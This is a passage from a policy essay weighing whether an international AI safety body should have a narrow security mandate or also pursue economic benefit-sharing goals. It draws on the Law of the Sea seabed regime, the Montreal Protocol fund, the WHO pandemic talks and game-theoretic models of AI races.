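The broad mandate is the best of the three options if members can judge the safety work, but otherwise it is the worst. With these numbers, the two mandates are equally good when members notice 37.5 per cent of the value of the testing. So the case for a narrow mandate depends more on how well members can observe the safety work than on the number of goals. Members might observe it better if, for instance, outside experts planted known flaws in test models and counted how many the body found.

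The result also fails when the tasks support each other. Suppose half the value of testing depends on incident reports from abroad, and only officials trained by the body send them. The security-only body then produces 100 instead of 200, while even the badly balanced broad body produces 179. This is a serious objection, because a safety body will probably need informed contacts in many countries. But training people to recognise and report incidents is safety work, so a security-only mandate can include it without having to address lost exports or the sharing of company profits.

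The mandate could also address the problem by reserving posts for testers. If it reserves 80, the broad body gets back to 224 in the example. This protects the number of testers but not the quality of their work, since a director can still put the best people and most of management's attention into whatever impresses the members.

Two further points weaken the argument. A security-only body also has several tasks, and it may publish many routine model evaluations, which members can count, while neglecting less visible preparation for a loss of control. The economic task may also be harder to measure than the safety task. If the body had to work out how much of a country's lost income AI had caused, its staff might prefer to carry out inspections, and the economic goal would suffer instead of the safety goal. Neither of the two economics papers deals with international organisations, so they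 give a reason to be cautious about ranking the two goals equally but don't estimate how much damage that would do.

Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* makes a simpler case for focus. It assigns autonomous weapons to arms control, facial recognition to human rights, and the spread of AI to poorer economies to development, and argues that each field needs its own kind of institution. This seems right about expertise, but the fields are harder to keep apart in practice because safety techniques and AI capabilities overlap. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, points out that some safety measures require advanced capabilities and that work on others may advance capabilities. A body that shares such techniques therefore also has to decide who gets powerful technology. That decision belongs in a security mandate because spreading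 the technology can be dangerous, and it doesn't require the body to track countries' export earnings.

### Keeping powerful states in

A safety body without the United States or China can't inspect most of the developers that matter. Redistribution would cost those two countries the most, so each redistributive clause may give them another reason to stay out. The best-known precedent is the deep-seabed mining regime.

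The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea covers most of what states do at sea, including navigation and fishing. Part XI deals with minerals on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, which it treats as the common heritage of mankind. It provided for an International Seabed Authority that would license mining, collect payments, share the proceeds and have its own mining company, the Enterprise.

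The conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, but President Reagan refused to sign it. He noted that the countries voting against or abstaining produced more than 60 per cent of the world's gross national product (Reagan Library, 1982). A drafter of an AI mandate could face the same mismatch between votes and resources. That December, a British minister told the House of Lords that Britain also found the terms on seabed mining and technology transfer unacceptable (Hansard, 1982). When the Convention was about to take effect in 1994, Iceland was the only developed country among the 64 states that had joined (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 1994).

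Governments then removed or softened most of Part XI's redistributive terms through the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994).

| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Member states had to fund one of its mine sites | No duty to fund any site; the Enterprise starts with joint ventures |
| Technology | Miners had to make their technology available to the Enterprise | Buyers seek it on the open market; if that fails, the Authority may ask miners and their governments to help |
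| Output | The Authority limited production | Production follows "sound commercial principles", without preferential market access |
| Losses of mineral exporters on land | The Authority was to assist developing countries that suffered | Assistance stays, but only miners' payments and voluntary contributions may fund it |

The 1994 text also changed who controlled the Authority. It offered a seat on the 36-member Council to the country with the largest economy, which meant the United States. It allowed a majority in any one of the Council's four voting groups to block a substantive decision, and it cancelled the review conference at which other states might have amended the rules against American wishes.

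Several industrial countries soon joined. According to LegaCarta's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, Germany joined in October 1994, Greece in 1995, and France and Finland in 1996. This suggests that redistribution had kept them out, but the rewrite changed the voting rules at the same time as the redistribution terms, so nobody can tell how much each change mattered. Reagan's statement listed five groups of problems, and the forced transfer of private technology appeared in only one of them. The others included the decision-making rules, the amendment procedure and the lack of assured access for future miners. Compromise was also easier by 1994, because faith in markets had grown and commercial mining still seemed far away.

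The United States did not join after the rewrite, even though the changes were designed most carefully to satisfy it. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention* (2026) records that the United States signed the 1994 Agreement within days and that the Senate's foreign relations committee twice recommended joining. The full Senate never took up the committee's recommendations.

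People still dispute whether Reagan would have accepted the treaty without Part XI. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* quotes his diary for 29 June 1982, which records his decision not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* quotes Reagan's former Secretary of State, George Shultz, who recalled that the administration had promised to support ratification if its demands on seabed mining were met. Both sources are partisan. The diary is better evidence of Reagan's private view, while Shultz describes what American negotiators told other governments.

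The United States now plans to mine without the Authority. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to speed up permits for mining in international waters. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a large, mineral-rich part of the Pacific, companies have applied for or received American rights to an area about half the size of the one set aside for mining under the international system, according to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Some of the claims overlap areas that the Authority has reserved to benefit developing countries. The treaty has 172 parties, yet commercial mining has not begun anywhere, and the Authority delayed its mining rules again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

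Judging by the seabed case, clauses that force companies to hand over technology are likely to repel the states where those companies are based. The effect is probably stronger for AI than it was in 1982, because companies own their AI models, whereas nobody owned the seabed. But dropping such clauses may not be enough to bring in a powerful state that can act alone. The United States could hope to mine the seabed without help, but it can't protect its computers from every dangerous model released abroad. A safety body might therefore offer it something that the Seabed Authority couldn't.

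The same concern can also support a wider agenda. Powerful states may want one if it brings in countries whose cooperation they need, since negotiators can trade an economic benefit for a concession on safety. The Law of the Sea Convention covered a wide range of issues, and Reagan's statement acknowledged that its rules on navigation and overflight served American interests, but the United States still didn't sign it. The Congressional Research Service notes that opponents of ratification argue the United States already enjoys most of the Convention's benefits without joining. A wider agenda is therefore more likely to bring in a powerful state if that state can get the benefits only by joining.

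### When poorer states oppose a wider mandate

Rich countries sometimes want an international body to have a broader mandate than poor countries do. In the 1990s the United States and some European governments wanted the World Trade Organization to take up labour standards, such as the right to form unions and the ban on forced labour. Many developing countries, including India and Malaysia, objected because they feared that rich countries would use these standards as an excuse to keep out goods made by low-paid workers.

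At the WTO's Singapore conference in 1996, ministers endorsed labour standards in principle but named the ILO as the competent body. They also declared that nobody should question the comparative advantage of low-wage countries. The dispute returned at the Seattle conference in 1999, after President Clinton told a newspaper that he eventually wanted trade sanctions to back labour standards. His remark angered many delegates from developing countries. The dispute contributed to the conference's collapse, as did quarrels over farm trade and complaints about closed meetings. The WTO has never adopted general labour standards, and the United States and the European Union have put labour clauses in their own trade agreements instead.

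Labour standards would have placed obligations on poorer states, while most proposals for sharing AI's gains would give them something. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of whether Kenya would oppose a fund for lost service exports, but it is more relevant to economic clauses that impose duties. If a mandate allowed the body to set minimum pay for the workers who label AI training data, or to discourage companies from automating jobs, governments that compete on low costs might suspect protectionism again. "Economic goals" is too vague a phrase for a drafter who wants their support, because these governments will ask who has to pay or change their laws.

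### Speed

If one treaty covers two subjects and neither can take effect alone, both must wait until negotiators agree on the slower one. For AI this delay could be harmful, because a new model can find dangerous software flaws within weeks, whereas treaty talks take years.

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement is a current example. WHO members adopted it in May 2025 after three years of work. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that the committee vote was 124 to 0, with 11 abstentions. But members postponed an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and companies that used them would provide benefits in return. The Agreement already promises the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of participating manufacturers' production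 in a pandemic emergency, partly as a donation, but the annex has to settle how this will work.

The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. A 17-page draft from late April contained 450 pairs of brackets, which mark wording still in dispute, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* (2026). Delegates disagreed about whether companies would owe money, licences, technical help or medical products, and about what would trigger these duties. They had not settled whether modified versions of a pathogen counted. The European Union had informally suggested an open route that would let some users obtain data without binding obligations. Developing countries regarded this as a way to opt out of sharing benefits.

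The World Health Assembly then extended the talks by up to a year. Adopting the annex is critical for opening the Agreement for signature (WHO, 2026). Delegations moved closer in the eighth round, in September, but did not reach consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO* that a few delegations saw no reason to rush.

The ninth round ended on 13 November without a finished annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Three more rounds are planned for January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), which quotes the Brazilian co-chair on "significant progress". Even if the negotiators meet the target, they will have completed the text two years after the Agreement was adopted, and countries will still have to ratify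 it.

Developing countries and their advocates blame the length of the talks on resistance to benefit sharing, not on benefit sharing itself. In *WHA79*, written for the Third World Network, Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) say one of the main causes of delay was developed countries' reluctance to accept a binding contract at the moment users obtain pathogen data. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, argues that the talks could have ended sooner if negotiators had worked from those countries' proposals. That may well be true, but the same could be said of rich countries' proposals. A drafter estimating how long a broad treaty will take has to allow for the resistance, whoever is to blame for it.

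Medicines Law & Policy argues that the PABS talks would probably have been much easier if the main Agreement had contained firmer commitments on sharing technology and know-how. On this view, negotiators saved time in 2025 by leaving out the hard economic questions, then lost that time in 2026. This is awkward for supporters of a narrow mandate, because a security-only AI treaty could have the same problem if poorer states kept raising the missing subjects at every later meeting.

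The comparison with AI is also imperfect because poorer states have less to withhold. A country where an outbreak starts has samples that vaccine makers elsewhere need, and it can refuse to share them, as Indonesia did with bird flu in 2007. Benefits are partly given in return for those samples, so a pandemic treaty without benefit sharing might have been quicker to write but useless in an outbreak. With AI, the developers and governments of a few countries hold most of the information about dangerous models, so frontier AI states could more easily conclude a safety agreement without poorer states.

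Drafters can avoid most of the delay the WHO faced by letting the safety rules take effect before the economic part is ready. But this would also remove the pressure to finish the economic part, so states that want it may refuse to sign the safety rules until it is finished.

A narrow subject does not guarantee quick agreement either. Nabil describes a General Assembly resolution of October 2023 that only stressed the need to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapons. Five countries, including India and Russia, still voted against it, and eight abstained, including China, Israel and Turkey. Nabil concludes that the UN should begin with less divisive, non-military uses of AI. A security-only body could leave out weapons, which are an especially difficult subject, but inspections of AI laboratories would also touch on military secrets. The Pandemic Agreement is therefore evidence that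 economic terms can delay rules on which states otherwise largely agree, but not that states would agree on AI inspections.

### Technical credibility

A warning about a dangerous model helps only if governments, including the developer's own, believe it. They are more likely to believe it if the people who issue it have nothing to gain from the result. Gardels similarly hopes that disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside can counterbalance companies and national security interests.

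Economic tasks can give the body a stake in what its inspectors find. Suppose a country receives free computing power worth $50 million a year on condition that it follows the safety rules. The country then has a reason to press inspectors not to report a breach, and other countries have a reason to doubt the result if the inspectors find nothing. A levy on developers to fund the economic programme could create a similar problem, because the body would depend on the growth of companies whose models it might have to stop. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long combined inspections with technical aid, so it is at least possible to do both.

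Governments may still distrust a purely technical body, because most people with the right skills work in a few countries and companies. If these experts tell an African government which models its hospitals may not use, that government may suspect them of protecting their own countries' lead. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety requirements should not unduly limit the use of AI against poverty or perpetuate old inequities. A body that ignores these effects could lose the support of most of its members, even if its tests are excellent.

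This objection is sound, but answering it doesn't require the body to redistribute anything. The mandate could oblige the body to estimate what each proposed safety rule would cost poorer countries before members vote on it. It could also give those countries real voting power, as the seabed regime does by making developing states one of the Council's voting groups, with the power to block decisions. Separate staff for inspections and benefits would help too, though the same members would still control both budgets.

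Nabil argues that even a technical body would struggle to agree on its priorities, because experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI, whereas the major powers broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful. This objection was stronger in about 2023, when the essay appeared, than it is now. AI systems have since found serious software flaws that anyone can check, and a body could report on such abilities without first settling the debate about loss of control. But where experts disagree, a narrow mandate won't make the body's conclusions look neutral.

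### Leaving economics to economic institutions

The World Bank, the IMF, the ILO and the international tax talks already cover most of the economic issues. An AI body with economic goals would have to hire similar experts and ask the same ministries for the same data. It might also give a government different advice from the World Bank's, and the government could then pick whichever it preferred. Nabil recommends starting AI programmes within existing UN agencies for different reasons, arguing that the problems vary by field and that UN members are too divided to run one broad agency well.

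If applied fully, that recommendation is also an argument against a new safety body. Nabil opposes a single global AI agency of the kind many leaders have proposed. Supporters of a security-only mandate can answer that existing institutions are much stronger in economics than in AI safety.

But an institution that covers the right subject may lack the necessary powers. When trade ministers left labour standards to the ILO, they chose an organisation with the relevant expertise, but one that relies mainly on reporting and persuasion. Their choice also meant that no WTO sanctions would back the standards. An AI mandate that leaves economic matters to the World Bank could likewise provide no remedy for lost export income, because the Bank mostly makes loans.

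The better solution is to extend an existing institution's task and specify who will pay. The 1994 seabed agreement does this by pairing a specialised body with development institutions. If seabed mining lowers the price or volume of a developing country's mineral exports and seriously harms its economy, the International Seabed Authority is to help from a special fund, working where appropriate with existing development institutions that have the expertise. The Authority raises the money and identifies the loss, and a development bank can deliver the aid. Commercial mining has not begun, so the arrangement is untested.

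A security-only AI body could share what it learns about the spread of AI systems with the World Bank or the IMF, which could measure lost service exports and, if necessary, create a grant programme to compensate for them. The shareholders of those institutions would have to approve any such programme, and the United States has the largest vote in both. Keeping the economic task out of the AI body would protect the safety work from a dispute over money, but countries that want compensation would still have to win that dispute at the World Bank or the IMF.

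## The case for adding economic goals

Advocates of a broad mandate argue from justice and from self-interest. The justice argument is that people who bear a technology's burdens have a claim on its gains and should have a say in its rules. The self-interest argument is that if frontier AI states share some of their gains, more countries may accept the safety rules, fewer may race to build dangerous systems, and fewer may become unstable. A drafter should keep the two arguments separate because they imply different recipients and different amounts.

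### What justice supports

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives five arguments that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it.

The first argument starts from human rights. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that rights to food, health and education now depend on technology, so those who control a useful technology may have a duty to help when governments fail. They concede that AI may not yet be necessary for most of these rights, and that this claim ends once people's basic needs are met.

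The second argument, which has no such limit, is that developers ought to do something extraordinarily good if they can do it at little cost to themselves. Critics can reply that advanced AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small compared with the possible benefit, though they acknowledge that some philosophers care about the absolute cost.

The first two arguments for sharing technology appeal to the collective creation of knowledge and to injustice in the world economy. The third concerns luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and sharing technology is one way to reduce such unfairness.

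These arguments apply equally to a call-centre worker in Manila who has lost a job to AI and a farmer in Malawi who has lost nothing to it. They are reasons to spread AI's benefits, but not to compensate anyone in particular.

A claim based on losses would favour the worker in Manila, but people who lose customers to a cheaper competitor are not normally owed anything. Nobody compensated the makers of typewriters, for example. The best answer to this objection is that many countries tax the winners from economic change and use some of the money to support the losers, but a government usually can't tax winners who live abroad. On this view, the worker is asking for a kind of insurance that exists within countries but not between them, which seems more reasonable than asking for damages.

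Countries may also have a claim on AI's profits because they contributed to AI. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) lists workers, users, data contributors, public research and energy supplies in many countries among the sources of AI's value. It concludes that the country where an AI company is headquartered doesn't have the only legitimate claim on the profits. Wages may already have settled the claim of a Kenyan who labelled training data, but many people whose writing went into the same data received nothing.

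This leaves open which institution should pay. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer a standard for judging institutions without proposing a particular one, and a World Bank grant programme could meet that standard as well as an AI body could. Justice is therefore a reason to add economic goals to the AI body's mandate only if no other institution will take them on.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the claim to a say in the rules separately from the claim to benefit. A country can have either a vote or money without the other, so even a security-only mandate can satisfy the claim to a say.

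### The joining calculation

Negotiators use *issue linkage* when they discuss two subjects together so that a gain on one can make up for a concession on the other. ICT4Peace (2026) predicts that no binding regime on extreme AI risks will win broad support unless access to AI is part of the same bargain.

A state joins if its safety gain from joining, plus any transfer it receives, at least equals its cost of compliance. The cost includes inspectors' salaries and the income the state gives up by turning away developers who won't follow the rules. The transfer can be money or anything else the state values. Suppose two states host large data centres and a third exports office services. The numbers in this example are invented.

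| Country | Safety gain | Cost of compliance | Transfer needed | Income already lost to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First data-centre host | 5 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Second data-centre host | 5 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Service exporter | 5 | 3 | 0 | 30 |

If a frontier AI state gains 100 when both hosts join, it can pay them 14 in total and still be 86 better off. But the service exporter joins without payment, so a purely self-interested frontier AI state would pay it nothing, even though the exporter has lost the most. Self-interest is a reason to pay countries that could cause trouble by staying out, but the case for paying countries because they have suffered losses rests on a claim based on costs.

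The calculation must count only the safety gained by joining. If a host would get 4 of its 5 points anyway because other countries follow the rules, joining adds only 1 point and the host needs a transfer of 11. The same applies to the frontier AI state. If the first host's participation provides 98 of the 100 points, it makes no sense to pay the second host 7 for the remaining 2. Getting nearly every country to join may be worth paying for if the danger is criminals misusing AI, since they can operate from almost anywhere. It matters less for rules on training the largest models, since only a few countries can host that training.

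A penalty for staying out reduces the transfer needed to persuade a host to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal by Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify countries' compliance with safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If a host would otherwise need a transfer of 7 to join, and losing that trade would cost it 4, it will join for 3.

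The transfer may even have to go to the leading state. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a state ahead in an AI race can rationally agree to stop racing even if it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, provided that victory isn't too valuable and the risk of disaster is high enough. If the leader still refuses, the laggard can offer it concessions. A broader bargain may therefore not always benefit poorer countries.

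In all these cases, the payment is a reward for accepting and keeping safety obligations. The calculation therefore supports a security mandate that uses economic benefits as inducements. An advocate who wants economic goals to rank equally with safety also needs the argument from justice.

### How money helped the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol offers good evidence for paying countries to join, though supporters of a narrow mandate can also cite its clearly defined scope. China and India stayed out at first. Both wanted to produce cheap refrigerators, which used chemicals the treaty restricted. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

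The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund began in 1991 with a three-year budget of $160 million. Its three-year budgets then stayed between $450 million and $573 million until 2023, and rose to $965 million for 2024–2026. By June 2026 it had provided $4.5 billion and approved 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. That averages about $425,000 a project. The Protocol now has 197 member countries.

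The Fund sets its payments much as the joining calculation does. A panel of experts estimates how much developing countries need in order to comply, and the members then negotiate the budget. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that the panel presented its first estimate for 2027–2029 in July, for negotiation in November. The Fund doesn't give developing countries a share of the profits that chemical companies make from substitutes. The Fund is an inducement within a treaty whose main purpose is to prevent harm.

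Some of the money also improves monitoring. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define 98th meeting executive committee* describes a $9.25 million funding window for three pilot projects that help developing countries detect unexpected emissions. An AI body could similarly pay for computer emergency teams that report AI incidents. These teams would benefit the countries that receive them and everyone who reads their reports.

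The Fund probably helped bring in China and India, but it wasn't the only incentive. The Protocol also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and it gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, so nobody can tell how many countries would have joined for the money alone.

AI is also a harder case because a data centre can return to forbidden training within hours, while a factory that has replaced its equipment has little reason to go back to the old chemicals. Some AI technology might also help someone build a weapon, which the substitute chemicals did not. A drafter could copy the Fund's method of estimating compliance costs but would need to add stronger inspections.

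### Trade offers in alliance talks

The best statistical evidence on issue linkage comes from military alliances. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), the political scientist Paul Poast combined a database of alliance treaties with his own data on failed negotiations, because signed treaties alone can't show whether an economic offer helps. He compared talks that included a trade offer with otherwise similar talks that did not, a technique called matching.

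Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, reports that between 1860 and 1945, economic offers raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points, enough to raise a 40 per cent chance of success to 76 per cent.

He also tested whether states kept their promises to buffer states, which lie between two countries that have recently fought each other. Allies have good reason to abandon buffer states, because they are likely to be invaded and dangerous to defend. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those in other alliances, and their allies violated the terms less often.

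Poast's later article, *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (2013), reports that trade offers had no positive effect on alliance talks between 1815 and 1859. One possible reason is that trade treaties became common in Europe only after Britain and France signed one in 1860. Whatever the reason, the result counts against the dissertation's conclusion that linkage should be useful "in nearly any context".

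Matching is limited too, because it accounts only for differences the researcher has measured. If governments offered trade mainly when they already expected to agree, some of the 36 points would be due to their existing willingness rather than the offer.

An AI safety treaty differs from these alliances in three ways. Allies usually wanted military protection from each other, while a country might see AI inspections only as a burden. Trade provisions can benefit both sides, whereas a transfer to a poorer country is an expense for the state that offers it. A few allies can also settle a bargain more easily than 150 governments. I would take Poast's work as good evidence that linkage can rescue a negotiation, but I would not use the 36-point figure as a forecast for AI.

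The slow talks on the Pandemic Agreement don't contradict his results, because the countries that would have to pay resisted the link. Linkage is more likely to speed up a negotiation if the countries that would pay support it from the start.

### How the bargain fails

Three problems can prevent a deal even when the frontier AI state's gain far exceeds the transfers. The first is that recipients may not believe the state's promise to share benefits. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that a country that plans around promised benefits may end up more vulnerable than before if the frontier AI state withdraws them.

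In the example, each host needs 7. If it thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance of being paid, it needs a promise of 14, and the two promises total 28. At 10 per cent they total 140, which is more than the frontier AI state gains. The bargain fails once the hosts put the chance of being paid below 14 per cent. Paying in stages helps, because each side risks only one stage at a time. The frontier AI state can also deposit the money with a third party that pays out when inspectors confirm compliance.

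Money is especially hard to promise credibly to a country that is giving up its own AI research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race in which the leader offers the laggard regular payments to stop. While the laggard stays out, the leader moves further ahead, until the laggard can't catch up and the leader has no more reason to pay. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume its research before that point. The leader foresees that and plans to stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning repeats back to the first day, so the deal fails from the start. A single payment at the start also fails, because the laggard can take the money and continue its research.

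Payments work in some versions of the model, such as when discoveries come slowly. When ordinary AI advances come quickly but the decisive breakthrough is far off, a different deal can succeed where payments fail. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. This keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

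This arrangement works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three behind, the leader no longer considers the threat serious enough to justify sharing. Most developing countries are much further behind than any laggard that could make such a threat, so this mechanism gives frontier AI states no reason to share with them.

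The second problem is that countries may hold out for more. Suppose the frontier AI state gets its 100 only if both hosts join. If one accepts 7, the other can demand up to 93. If each demands 55, the total of 110 is more than the frontier state gains and the deal fails, although a deal could have left all three better off. A host can also exaggerate its cost of compliance, or announce an ambitious AI programme in the hope of being paid to cancel it. Independent estimates like those of the ozone treaty's expert panel make exaggeration harder. Letting the treaty take effect without every country weakens each country's bargaining position, provided the safety rules still work with a few countries missing.

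The third problem is that the transfer itself may add risk. Suppose the frontier AI state compensates other states with access to a powerful model, and the danger of theft or misuse in each host country reduces its safety by 45. Its gain falls from 100 to 10, less than the 14 it is transferring. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes only "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms and data, which should reduce this risk. Cash is safer, though a government can use it to buy chips.

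### Sharing and races

Sharing could also make a race less dangerous, because a government that expects a share of the winner's revenue, and access to its medicines and models, has less reason to cut corners to win. Dennis and colleagues list this as a geopolitical motive for benefit sharing, as long as the promises are credible. The United States could, for example, give allies monitored access to its best models if they help to stop dangerous ones from spreading. It could also offer defensive technology to a rival in return for halting a particular line of research.

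How much the United States would have to offer depends on what it asks for. A country might agree to report AI incidents in return for cheap computing power. But a government that gives up its own advanced AI programme would probably want some control over the winner's programme, such as a veto on deploying the most powerful systems, so the winner would have to share power as well as benefits. A rival's restraint may be the most valuable concession, but an ordinary benefit-sharing clause is unlikely to secure it.

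Some kinds of sharing can make a race worse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to deploy a powerful technology. At each step, a state can deploy what it has or wait. Waiting gives it time to learn how to use the technology safely, but its rival may win in the meantime. If there is a disaster, each state loses 1. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses an amount between 0 and 1, called enmity, which is high if the loser regards its rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster.

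If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits. Giving it better technology then brings it into the race and raises the risk of a disaster. If enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance of winning, it gambles on technology it barely understands. Helping it catch up then lowers the risk, because it can get the same performance more safely.

Even sharing safety methods can backfire. In one modelled race between two states with low enmity, both avoid deploying their most powerful version of the technology if each attempt has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If safety research cuts that chance to 16 per cent, both deploy it throughout the race, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for AI. The model covers only states that are racing, so it is not a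 reason to withhold a crop-disease app from Malawi.

Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model, which is a reason to prefer benefits that make a rival's victory less threatening, such as revenue or medicines, over those that mainly make the rival's own AI more capable. A mandate that refers only to "sharing AI's benefits" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of benefit.

### Economic loss as a cause of insecurity

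Some advocates argue that economic losses from AI are themselves a security problem. Dennis and colleagues say that widespread job losses could lead to political polarisation, a backlash against AI and antisocial behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) warns of "deep instability" if countries miss out on AI's gains while suffering its harms. If these advocates are right, even a security-only body should pay attention to exports and jobs.

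The argument works only if AI causes a large loss, the loss causes unrest or a change in government policy, and the result endangers other countries. There is still little evidence for the first step, since the measured losses are small and the findings are mixed. Unrest may also stay within one country's borders.

The danger could spread abroad in at least two ways, though both are conjectures for now. Skilled office workers who lose their jobs might turn to online fraud, which AI makes easier. A government short of foreign currency might invite developers who want to avoid safety rules, much as some small states host companies that want to avoid tax. If one of the data-centre hosts loses an export industry and comes to value the developers' fees 10 points more, its cost of compliance rises from 12 to 22, and the transfer it needs rises from 7 to 17.

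A safety body has a good reason to monitor large export losses and warn its members about them. The case for having it pay compensation is weaker. If money went to countries in proportion to the danger they posed, a government that kept order after losing an industry would get less than one that let criminals operate. A drafter who wants to help every country with a similar loss has to argue from justice instead of safety.

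### A framework that combines both

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025) combines economic and safety goals in one proposal. It defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and access to them, "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Non-proliferation is therefore part of benefit sharing itself, not just a condition a country must meet to receive benefits.

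Non-proliferation is fairly easy to combine with giving countries money, because money doesn't directly give them a dangerous model. It conflicts much more often with technology transfer. A model that helps a hospital develop medicines may also help someone design a toxin. If the mandate only ranks the three pillars equally, the body's staff won't know what to do when a member asks for such a model. The mandate could let the body refuse a technology on safety grounds but require it to offer a safer tool or money of similar value instead. The country would still benefit, and the body wouldn't have to choose between fairness and safety each time.

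The Oxford initiative recommends a review, led by developing countries, of how deployed AI helps and harms people in those countries. The review would cover local risks such as disinformation and biometric surveillance. This proposal would fit almost any mandate. A safety body could use the review to find dangers that testing in California or Beijing had missed, and an economic body could use it to decide which programmes to fund.

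Frontier AI states could also share benefits without an international body, and they have begun to. Dennis and colleagues mention a United States partnership that pledged $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries, and a Chinese initiative that names "shared benefits" as a basic principle. The American pledge is less than a third of the ozone fund's average yearly budget for 2024–2026. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* calls for arrangements that don't depend too heavily on either country. Poorer countries may get better offers when the two compete, but each donor can then ask for diplomatic loyalty instead of safe AI practices. A common fund that published its conditions and gave recipients votes would make such demands harder, though the United States and China might be less willing to pay for it.

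## Sharing technology through computing power, model access and training

If the mandate includes economic goals, its drafters have to choose what the body will provide. Dennis and colleagues sort the options by stage of production. A state or company can share the resources used to build AI systems, such as compute, skilled people and data, or access to the finished systems, or the money those systems earn. Recipients can spend money on anything, including things unrelated to AI, but someone has to collect it from companies or taxpayers first. Most existing offers, including the American and Chinese ones, consist of resources or access.

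The best form of sharing depends on what the recipient wants to do. A health ministry that needs a tool for reading X-rays can manage with model access, but a country that wants to decide how AI systems behave in its languages needs its own computing power, data and trained people.

| Instrument | Who supplies it | Who decides who gets it | Harm it helps with | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
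| Shared regional compute | Governments and donors pay; a few foreign companies make the chips | The governments that own the centre | Dependence on foreign cloud services | Lost export income; dependence on foreign chips |
| Subsidised or tiered prices | AI developers, or donors who pay part of the bill | The developer, or the donor | Slow adoption, where price is the obstacle | Lost export income; dependence, which may grow |
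| Open models | Developers who publish their models' weights | Nobody, once the weights are public | Dependence on foreign developers | Lost export income; the need for compute |
| Training and local evaluation | Universities, companies, UN agencies and donor governments | Usually the donor and the host government together | Slow adoption; some retraining of displaced workers | Most of the lost export income |

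### Shared computing power

Most of the cost of a computing centre is in its chips and buildings, so an idle centre costs nearly as much as a busy one. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* summarises a discussion in which Martin Tisné warned of "white elephant" data centres that few people use. Small countries can reduce this risk by jointly paying for one centre and sharing its time, much as European states share the particle-physics laboratory CERN. A committee then ranks the applications for time and can favour, for example, users in the poorest member countries or projects in health.

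Europe's experience suggests that demand for linking computers across borders is easy to overestimate. EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, is trying to connect national supercomputers for AI work. *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (2026) names two obstacles. Few well-defined projects need to combine machines in different countries, although work on sensitive data that can't leave its country of origin is one possible case. There is also no lasting business model for letting one country's researchers use another's machines. A jointly owned centre avoids the first obstacle, but its members still have to agree on who pays when one country's researchers use most of the computing time.

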